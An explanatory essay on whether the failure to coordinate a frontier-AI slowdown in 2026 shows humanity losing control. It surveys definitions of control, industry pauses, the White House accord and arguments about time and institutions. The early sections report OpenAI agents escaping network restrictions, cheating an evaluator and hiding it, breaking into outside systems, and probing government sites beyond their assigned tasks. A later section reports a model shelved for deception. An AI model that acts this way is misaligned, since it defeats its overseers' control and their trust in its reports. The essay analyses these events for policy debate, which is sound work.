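# Does the failure to coordinate an AI slowdown show that humanity is losing control of advanced AI?

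## What does it mean to say that humanity is losing control of AI?

Some people argue that the failure of rival companies and governments to agree on a slowdown is a sign that humanity is losing control of advanced AI. Others reject this argument, partly because "control" can mean several things, and partly because they think companies and governments never seriously tried to reach an agreement, so the lack of one doesn't count as a failure.

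The argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In July 2026, employees of these companies did much to start it by publishing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. The signatories write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for deliberately setting the pace. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist,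 Jakub Pachocki.

The people who build the technology say that they could lose control of it, but they keep building it. On the lost-control reading, this is an example of declining human control. On the too-early reading, humans may still be in control, and the missing slowdown doesn't show otherwise because too little time has passed or people have tried too little. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause but don't want a pause itself.

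### Three kinds of control

Control of systems is people's ability to direct, correct and shut down particular AI systems. Control of the pace is society's ability to decide how fast companies develop frontier AI and to carry out that decision. Control of outcomes is people's ability to keep shaping what happens to their society as AI does more of the work and makes more of the decisions.

Any one of these kinds of control can exist without the other two. Suppose every model stops when its operator tells it to, but five companies are racing and no government can make them slow down. Banks, hospitals and ministries have also handed so many decisions to the models that switching them off would bring the country to a halt. People would then have control of the systems, but not the other two kinds.

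Humanity could control the pace of AI development without controlling the AI systems already in use. Suppose the United States and China have frozen the training of new models and keep inspectors in each other's data centres, but they acted too late. AI agents already in use, which carry out tasks by themselves, have copied themselves onto servers that nobody can find, and they run the power grids and payment systems in ways that officials can't overrule.

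Control of outcomes without the other two is close to what happened in the summer of 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from a group of experts that the UN General Assembly set up, describes the events. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. That same July the signatories were saying that nobody could set the pace. Yet society's affairs stayed in human hands: Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI, as Nolan reported, deactivated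 and encrypted the unreleased model involved. (The example isn't perfectly clean, since that last step restored some control of systems.)

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, dispute that control of systems failed even then. They argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do, because agents take harmful shortcuts when they have a fixed goal, no legitimate way of reaching it, and weak rules. They want courts to hold the company liable, and they think that talk of "loss of control" shifts the blame from the company to the model. They are right that "humanity" is too broad a term when the problem is one firm's poor security. But a company that carelessly builds a system it then can't constrain has still lost control of that system, whoever deserves the blame.

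The ambiguity is much older than modern AI. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on the history of such worries, begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared machines that could learn to outplay their designers. His model was the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which will not stop working when the apprentice wants it to. Later critics feared technology that its designers control well enough but that fails other people. In the essay's example, strangers take over a teenager's old laptop because the security industry designs its products for armies and large organisations. The political theorist Langdon Winner doubted that designers' intentions explain so much. On his account, as the essay presents it, a mature technology begins to have consequences only loosely connected to the people behind it. If so, people can lose control of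 outcomes even when no machine goes rogue and no one intends harm.

### What the official definitions cover

The best-known definition comes from the International AI Safety Report, a recurring scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The latest edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), defines a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". In the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the definition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

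This definition covers only the worst cases of losing control of AI systems. Companies could race to build AI at full speed without meeting it, as long as their models stayed obedient. It also excludes most failures to control outcomes. Researchers call the kind of loss it describes active loss of control. They distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own decisions stop mattering. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, even active loss of control will become a significant risk.

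Other bodies set a lower threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses nearly the same test in the press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which is that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents arguably met the UN panel's test for part of that summer, but they did not meet the Safety Report's, because OpenAI could still deactivate the model.

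None of these definitions mentions the pace of development. The missing slowdown is evidence about control over that pace, so anyone who concludes from it that humans are losing control in the Safety Report's sense needs an argument linking the two kinds of control.

### Losing, lost, and lost for good

"Losing control" describes a trend that can begin before control is lost. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes this distinction in an interview recounted by Gardels in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. He describes a gradual "loss-of-control transition", after which people no longer have a say in what happens. An earlier transition, which is much harder to see, occurs when the time left until AI reaches that level becomes shorter than the time researchers need to solve the control problem. If dangerous capability is three years away and a solution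 is five years away, humanity is losing control, even though every system still obeys its operators.

A slowdown changes this comparison by making the three years longer. Russell says that most of the people he talks to think the earlier point has already passed. That is a report of his colleagues' opinions, and nobody knows either duration. It also supports a weaker claim than the one in Gardels's title, since Russell puts the loss-of-control transition itself in the future in the quoted passage.

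Loss of control may also be reversible or irreversible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its scheme on the difference between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible", since responders can still work on the first kind. An irreversible loss is not necessarily disastrous, however, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) pointed out. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, but this hardly matters if the model is weak.

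Control of the pace of AI development looks easier to recover, because governments that did nothing this year can act next year. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, argues in *Stop AI Now* that the chance to act is shrinking, because each day there are more chips and data centres, AI companies get richer, and dependence on their products deepens. If Krueger is right, the loss of control can become irreversible without anyone choosing it.

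### Slowdown, pause, pacing, and what counts as failure

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast frontier AI capabilities grow. A pause is a temporary stop. Pacing, the form of slowdown that people proposed in 2026, lets development continue at a rate that safety work and outside checks can keep up with. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing the speed of development, going faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Leicht also complains that no one knows what this means in practice.

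*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a set capability level appear within a jurisdiction, which may be one country or many. Amodei's second essay on the subject, as outlined in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists pacing separately from a "speed limit" on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

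People who favour going slower can still want incompatible things. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei calling stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and governments to use the time to negotiate an international deal. Lifland might therefore regard an outcome that satisfied Amodei as a failure.

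In a coordinated slowdown, competing companies or countries each slow down on condition that the others do the same, because slowing down alone achieves little. As Krueger puts it, a one-country pause "expires" when rivals catch up.

Such a slowdown can fail to come about in four ways:

- Nobody attempts one.
- Somebody proposes one and the others refuse.
- The parties reach an agreement and then break it.
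- They keep an agreement that is too weak to change the pace.

How coordination failed matters. If nobody tried to coordinate, there is very little evidence of what an attempt would have achieved. A refusal shows something about what the parties want, and a broken agreement may show that they lacked verification, a way to check that each was keeping to the limit.

Calling a slowdown "too weak" requires a standard to judge it by. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift computing power from research on new capabilities to uses such as serving customers and safety work, with independent auditors checking the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, which they think is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over. If rival companies adopted the plan together,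 it would still be a coordinated slowdown because it would change the pace, whether or not the change was large enough to keep people safe.

Some events don't fit anything on the list. In mid-2026 the US government had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI stagger the release of another, as Nolan reported. This was one government acting alone, and it delayed people's access to finished models. Some outside experts also suspect that OpenAI crossed the risk threshold at which its own policy promises a pause. If they are right, OpenAI broke its own commitment rather than an agreement with rivals.

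### When a failure is evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when that hypothesis is true than when its rival is. Suppose a car goes through a junction without slowing. You would expect this if the brakes had failed, but also if the driver never touched the brake pedal, so by itself it is almost no evidence that the brakes failed. If you can see the driver stamping on the pedal, however, the car's failure to slow is strong evidence that the brakes are broken, because working brakes would almost certainly have slowed it.

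The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. For AI, that is the probability of seeing no coordinated slowdown if human control is declining, divided by the probability of seeing none if control is intact. A ratio of 1 should leave a person's belief unchanged, and a ratio above 1 should move it towards the view that control is declining, further as the ratio grows. The absence of a slowdown is very likely if control is declining, but it may be nearly as likely if control is intact and governments looked at the risks, judged the benefits larger and decided to carry on. The ratio also depends on exactly what people observed, so a year in which nobody proposed a slowdown will have a different ratio from a year in which every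 rival refused one.

### Three versions of the claim

The failure to coordinate a slowdown may itself be a loss of control. If society wants frontier AI to go slower and cannot make that happen, then by definition it does not control the pace. Krueger comes close to this view when he writes that there is a sense in which AI is already out of control, because its builders say they would like to slow down if they could. The argument depends on whether anyone could slow it down. Krueger also told Democracy Now! that governments could halt development if they chose to, because the supply chain for the hardware is so concentrated. Perhaps the companies have lost control of the pace, but governments still have control that they haven't used.

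The failure to coordinate a slowdown may instead contribute to a later loss of control. Every system might be under control today, but without a slowdown, dangerous capabilities would arrive before anyone knows how to manage them. Russell argues along these lines, as does Bengio in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. This is a forecast, and it would be wrong if researchers solved the control problem quickly, or if extra time made little difference to whether they solved it.

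The failure may instead be a symptom of weak institutions. Governments and companies that cannot arrange a slowdown may also be too weak to do other things that keeping control requires, such as making a company withdraw a dangerous model or keeping important decisions in human hands. In that case, the lack of a slowdown need not do any damage itself. The likelihood ratio matters most for this interpretation, because strong institutions might also have rejected the same proposals.

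## What has been tried to slow AI development, and what came of it?

By early December 2026, no group of rival companies or countries had publicly agreed to slow frontier AI together, which campaigners had been asking for since 2023. In the summer of 2026, employees of these companies made a milder request, and by the end of November OpenAI and Anthropic had each temporarily held back some of their training.

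Whether this record counts as a failure depends partly on what each step could have achieved. Some steps slow development directly by making a company train less than it otherwise would, or later. Others put in place things that could help slow it in future, such as outside inspectors who can tell whether a company is keeping a promise. Many steps, including the most famous, do neither.

### Open letters, 2023 to 2025

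In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter to every AI lab. The signatories wanted labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. No leading lab announced a pause, no government imposed one, and within four months Musk had unveiled a new AI company, xAI.

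Anthropic's chief executive thinks the labs were right not to pause in 2023. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so there was little misbehaviour to study. This view is convenient for someone whose company would have had to stop. But if the labs believed this at the time, they didn't want a pause, and the lack of one is little evidence of whether they could have arranged it.

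The same institute published a shorter statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. The signatories ranged from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. No government adopted the ban. Neither document limited the pace of AI development or included a way to check who was complying.

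### June and July 2026: requests from inside the industry

Amodei asked for government intervention before he asked for a slowdown. In June he proposed that the United States require companies to test their models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He thought President Trump's executive order on AI should have gone further, and complained that legislation moves very slowly while AI moves at "a lightning pace". Mandatory tests would give the government a way to slow AI development if a failed test could stop a company from training or releasing a model.

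The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. It had 1,171 signatures at one count and has since gained more. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that people would need to deliberately set the speed of automated AI development. That is narrower than a call to slow down, which is how people often describe it. The statement names no date, speed or limit, and it doesn't commit the signatories' employers to anything.

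Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Stephanie Chan of Google noted that AI leaders including Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

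So the statement is a request for tools and produced none. Schulman's comment suggests a more modest use for it, making it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. An engineer at Meta who worries about the pace now knows that Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and the chief scientist of OpenAI both signed. That probably makes later proposals easier to raise, though the effect is hard to measure.

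Researchers outside the companies have written more detailed proposals. Larsen and Dean's plan, described above, would cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, and it includes a percentage and a start date. No company has adopted it.

### August 2026: OpenAI pauses part of its training

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to hold back training in 2026. In early August, it stopped some internal work on its Astra model after finding it much better than earlier models at cybersecurity tasks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), the worry was that Astra might find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human help.

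On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cites the Hugging Face intrusion and, separately, early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety policy. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on Astra models for two weeks and, while it improved its safeguards, put later training plans on hold. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

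This did limit the pace, since a company stopped doing something that makes models more capable, but the limit was short-lived. By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and use was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). No rival had agreed to wait while OpenAI caught up on safety.

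### September 2026: the argument goes public

Siddiqui also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, though getting them to agree could be difficult. By then, warnings from former researchers were spreading widely online, and several employees had resigned over the summer. Jacob Coxon's resignation was among those that drew public attention. Such resignations put pressure on companies, but they don't limit the pace of development or create a way to limit it.

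Amodei's essay appeared around 12 September. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other is the Hugging Face incident. A group of agents with the same bad habits but greater abilities could, he fears, take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He then sets out three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

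1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for rivals to do by themselves, so governments would have to help.
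3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that the other side is complying.

Only the second and third steps could produce a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic committed itself to the first, embedded evaluators, and asked governments to make other companies match it. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but they are probably the most useful tool in the record, because an agreement between rivals is worth little if each suspects the others of cheating. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the institutions they oversee. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) says the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI also promised to admit them.

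Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. This is a rough standard for judging the delays that followed.

The other chief executives were divided. Altman supported pacing and said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures have significant costs. Days before Amodei's essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written that the company would work with other labs with or without government support, and would back international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, signed a White House agreement later that month that does not address speed.

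In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other, and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei (2026) applauds this in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline places no limits on AI development, and neither government could use it to verify how many chips the other is running or what it is training on them. Still, the two governments would need some regular channel before they could discuss limits. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests that August. The hotline didn't cause the treaty, but the same governments wanted both.

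### A second pause, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had searched federal government websites and gone beyond what anyone had asked them to do. Hours later, the company paused training of its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

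Within days, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

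The decision is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a release because of its own test results. It is weaker evidence of a slowdown, because a company can keep studying a shelved model, using it internally and training the next one. The training pause did slow development, but its effect is hard to separate from the ordinary reworking of a model that wasn't ready. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026), so customers waited perhaps about a month longer than planned for a new Astra model. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

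The same distinction applies to the US government's orders to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026, which held back finished models but not training. The orders did show that Washington could get companies to delay a product, a power that a future pacing policy might use.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is the closest thing in the record to a joint commitment by the rival American companies.

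Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls. First, the company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that the model doesn't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

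The accord does not limit the pace of development, since a company could satisfy all four layers while training models as fast as its chips allow. It does help build tools that a slowdown could use, mainly through the outside auditors. They check whether a company's monitoring works, but they can't yet check whether it is obeying a speed limit, because there isn't one. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings could be useful later because rivals who want to slow down together need somewhere to discuss it.

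The accord has no legal force either. The companies committed to its measures whether or not they eventually become law, which the text leaves open. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

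Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks already treated it as a success, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But on the day Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

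### November 2026: delays and draft rules

In early November, Altman told a UN Security Council briefing that developers should put off training a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will stay in control, as EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) reported. Taken literally, this rule is stricter than anything OpenAI had signed in September. It would limit the pace of development if someone other than the developer judged whether the case was strong enough.

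On 30 November, Amodei's second essay proposed who that someone might be. It outlines five principles for American legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by an investor, explains what several of them would involve:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they sell it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
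- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside testers with a licence, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release, or an internal training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The people whom Anthropic has already let in would become a legal requirement for every frontier company.
- **A speed limit.** The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
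- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would stop models that reach set capability thresholds without safety and security to match.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, and calls this the most far-reaching idea in the essay. That seems right. In September, Amodei also floated a cap on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds. Unlike a cap, a threshold slows only companies whose safety work has fallen behind. How much the principle slows frontier development would depend almost entirely on where the agency sets the thresholds and how strictly it judges the safeguards.

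Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but considers the safety standard that Anthropic offers as a model for others "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic took some steps without waiting for Congress. It had been working with embedded evaluators since September, and it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment work. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario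 Amodei, said the company would extend it if necessary. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, describes him as asking Congress to impose the same kind of brake on all of Anthropic's competitors.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial compared with a rival's lead, but it is only about a ninth of a year, and in September he hoped for an extra year or two. If other companies keep training in the meantime, the frontier may barely slow down, and Anthropic would just reach it later.

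The company also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit. It is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, which should delay each round of improvement by less than 14 days. The rule may matter more as a template, because it is simple enough to write into a contract or a law and an embedded evaluator could check compliance.

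A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, companies would share these limits and raise them only as safeguards prove effective. Parekh also notes that OpenAI names no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. Within a single day, two of the leading companies had publicly endorsed different limits.

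The third announcement of 30 November came from the UK Prime Minister's Office. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would be useful for pacing AI development if countries adopted them. But the four topics do not include a limit on development, and the compact is so far only a plan for negotiations. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December report in Business Quarter.

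The next chance to pass federal legislation comes in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, though the president would still have to sign it. In early December, Amodei's principles were still an outline, and no federal law backed them.

### Is "failure" the right word?

The 2023 letter failed in the sense that its signatories asked for a pause and didn't get one. "Failure" describes the July statement less well. Its signatories asked for tools, and five months later outside evaluators are working in Anthropic, OpenAI has promised the same, and there is a voluntary accord and a hotline, but the international effort they wanted has barely started.

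The public record contains no case of a frontier company offering its rivals a specific joint limit and being refused. Altman raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown with staff, Amodei wrote essays about it, and Zuckerberg objected to it in general. This falls somewhere between two of the four kinds of failure listed in the previous section: nobody attempting a slowdown, and somebody proposing one and being refused. The steps that companies or governments took together did not change the pace, and every step that did slow training was taken by one company alone.

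| Step | Date | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits the pace** | | |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on Astra | August 2026 | Two weeks, one company |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | September 2026 | One company, until it had more safeguards |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | Announced November 2026 | At least six weeks, one company |
| Anthropic's waiting period before research use | Announced November 2026 | Up to 14 days per model, experimental |
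| **Builds tools that could limit it later** | | |
| Embedded evaluators | From September 2026 | At work in Anthropic, promised by OpenAI |
| US-China incident hotline | September 2026 | A channel for reports, with no means of inspection |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Outside audits and regular meetings, all voluntary |
| **Does neither so far** | | |
| Open letter for a six-month pause | March 2023 | No leading lab paused |
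| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | No government adopted the ban |
| Amodei's call for mandatory testing | June 2026 | Proposal |
| US orders on Anthropic and OpenAI releases | Mid-2026 | Delayed access to finished models |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Asks for tools without building them |
| Resignations, including Jacob Coxon's | Summer 2026 | Public pressure only |
| Amodei's second and third steps | September 2026 | Would limit the pace if companies and governments agreed |
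| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Held back a release; the training pause is listed separately |
| Amodei's five legislative principles | 30 November 2026 | Would do both if Congress passed them |
| OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence | 30 November 2026 | Proposal with no enforcement |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed 30 November 2026 | Could build tools if countries sign it in 2027 |

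## Why might failing to slow down show that control is being lost?

People who see the failure to slow down as a sign of lost control have different reasons. David Krueger thinks nobody is in a position to stop AI. Stuart Russell thinks time is running out. Andrew Critch, Anthony Aguirre and others think competition is moving decisions from people to machines. Each argument has its own weak point, and numbering the premises makes it easier to find.

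### Nobody is in a position to stop

Krueger compares AI to a runaway train heading for a cliff that nobody can see. Stopping would take a long time because the US government would have to decide to act, then reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few other countries, and then get the rest of the world to join. Krueger doubts that even a chief executive who realised a model was dangerous could pause at the critical moment. More generally, he worries that there will be less and less of a "nexus" of control, meaning a place where somebody could decide to stop and make it happen.

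His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If nobody can slow a process down when they want to, nobody controls its pace.
2. The people who build frontier AI want it to go slower and can't make it.
3. Nobody else can make it go slower either.
4. So nobody controls the pace of frontier AI.

Premise 2 needs some care, because a company can stop its own training, as OpenAI and Anthropic both showed. But it can't slow its rivals on its own. In the interview that Gardels recounts, Russell says that investors would force out a chief executive who held back the next system until someone had solved the control problem. Russell adds that Amodei and Hassabis both said in 2026 that they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Amodei has since rejected a full stop, but he still wants AI to develop more slowly than it is now, which is all the premise requires.

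Premise 3 carries the most weight, and the obvious objection is that governments could slow AI down. Krueger himself has said that they could. But "could" is ambiguous here. Imagine a dam whose floodgate opens only when two rival towns turn their keys at the same time. The water is rising and neither town trusts the other. Between them the towns have everything they need to open the gate, yet no mayor can decide to open it and then see it open. If governments are in the same position, there is no nexus, even though the keys exist. (Whether they are stuck like this, or just prefer to leave the gate shut, is the subject of the next section.)

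A footnote to Krueger's remark about AI already being out of control points to the fifth item in *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, his list of ways to understand how people could gradually lose their influence without any AI rising up. It concerns information technology, which favours whatever organisations can measure and standardise. Suppose your bank charges you a fee by mistake. The person on the phone agrees with you, but the script has no option for a refund. The supervisor has a call-length target, and the manager who set it answers to someone who watches quarterly costs. They might all think you should get your money back, but none of them can give it to you. Krueger writes that this can happen "even with stupid AI", and that advertising, corporate media and money in politics may already be examples.

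The AI race looks a bit like that phone call. A worried researcher can appeal to the chief executive, who points to investors and rivals, and a government that might overrule them all points to China. But the footnote also makes the argument less specific to AI. Krueger admits that it's unclear how far back the change goes, and if the nexus began to disappear with call-centre scripts and television advertising, the failure to slow AI isn't a sign of anything new. Someone who already thought modern institutions work this way should learn fairly little from the events of 2026.

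### Less time than the problem needs

Russell's argument, which compares the time left with the time that a solution needs, doesn't depend on who could stop AI.

1. If AI becomes able to escape human control before anyone solves the control problem, people will lose control.
2. At its current speed, AI will get there first.
3. Nothing except a coordinated slowdown is likely to change the order.
4. No coordinated slowdown is coming.
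5. So people are on course to lose control.

Suppose that 4 years are left at the current pace of frontier AI and a solution needs 6. If frontier AI advanced at half that pace from today, those 4 years of progress would take 8, and the solution would arrive with 2 years to spare. Any pace up to two-thirds of the current one would be enough, because the same progress would then take at least 6 years.

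Waiting makes the necessary slowdown harsher. If it starts after *d* years, the remaining 4 − *d* years of progress have to last 6 − *d* years, so the highest safe speed is (4 − *d*)/(6 − *d*).

| Slowdown starts | Highest speed that leaves enough time |
|---|---|
| Now | Two-thirds of the current speed |
| After 1 year | Three-fifths |
| After 2 years | Half |
| After 3 years | One-third |
| After 4 years | Too late |

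On these numbers, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would close about 6 percent of the gap, and only if every other company waited too. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would close between half and all of it.

The table is based on the assumption that safety research continues at full speed while everything else slows. That may be wrong, since researchers learn some things only by studying more capable models. Suppose half of their progress depends on those models. Then when AI development runs at half speed, safety research runs at three-quarters speed and needs 8 years, exactly the time available under the slowdown. If all of their progress depends on better models, the time needed and the time available grow by the same factor, so no slowdown helps. Krueger says that many people in AI safety prefer to keep building for roughly this reason, and plan to stop later.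 He replies that the plan works only if they know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and nobody takes away their ability to stop in the meantime.

Premise 2 matters most, but the evidence for it is thin, mostly the opinions of people Russell talks to. Russell also says that company researchers admit they don't know how to solve the control problem and are "not really even working on it", because they have to release the next version. That must be an exaggeration, as Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve its alignment work. But if it's even partly true, the race is lengthening the 6 years needed to solve the control problem as well as shortening the 4 years available. A company that moved researchers from the next product to the control problem might cut the 6 years to 5, and then slowing AI development to four-fifths of its current speed would be enough.

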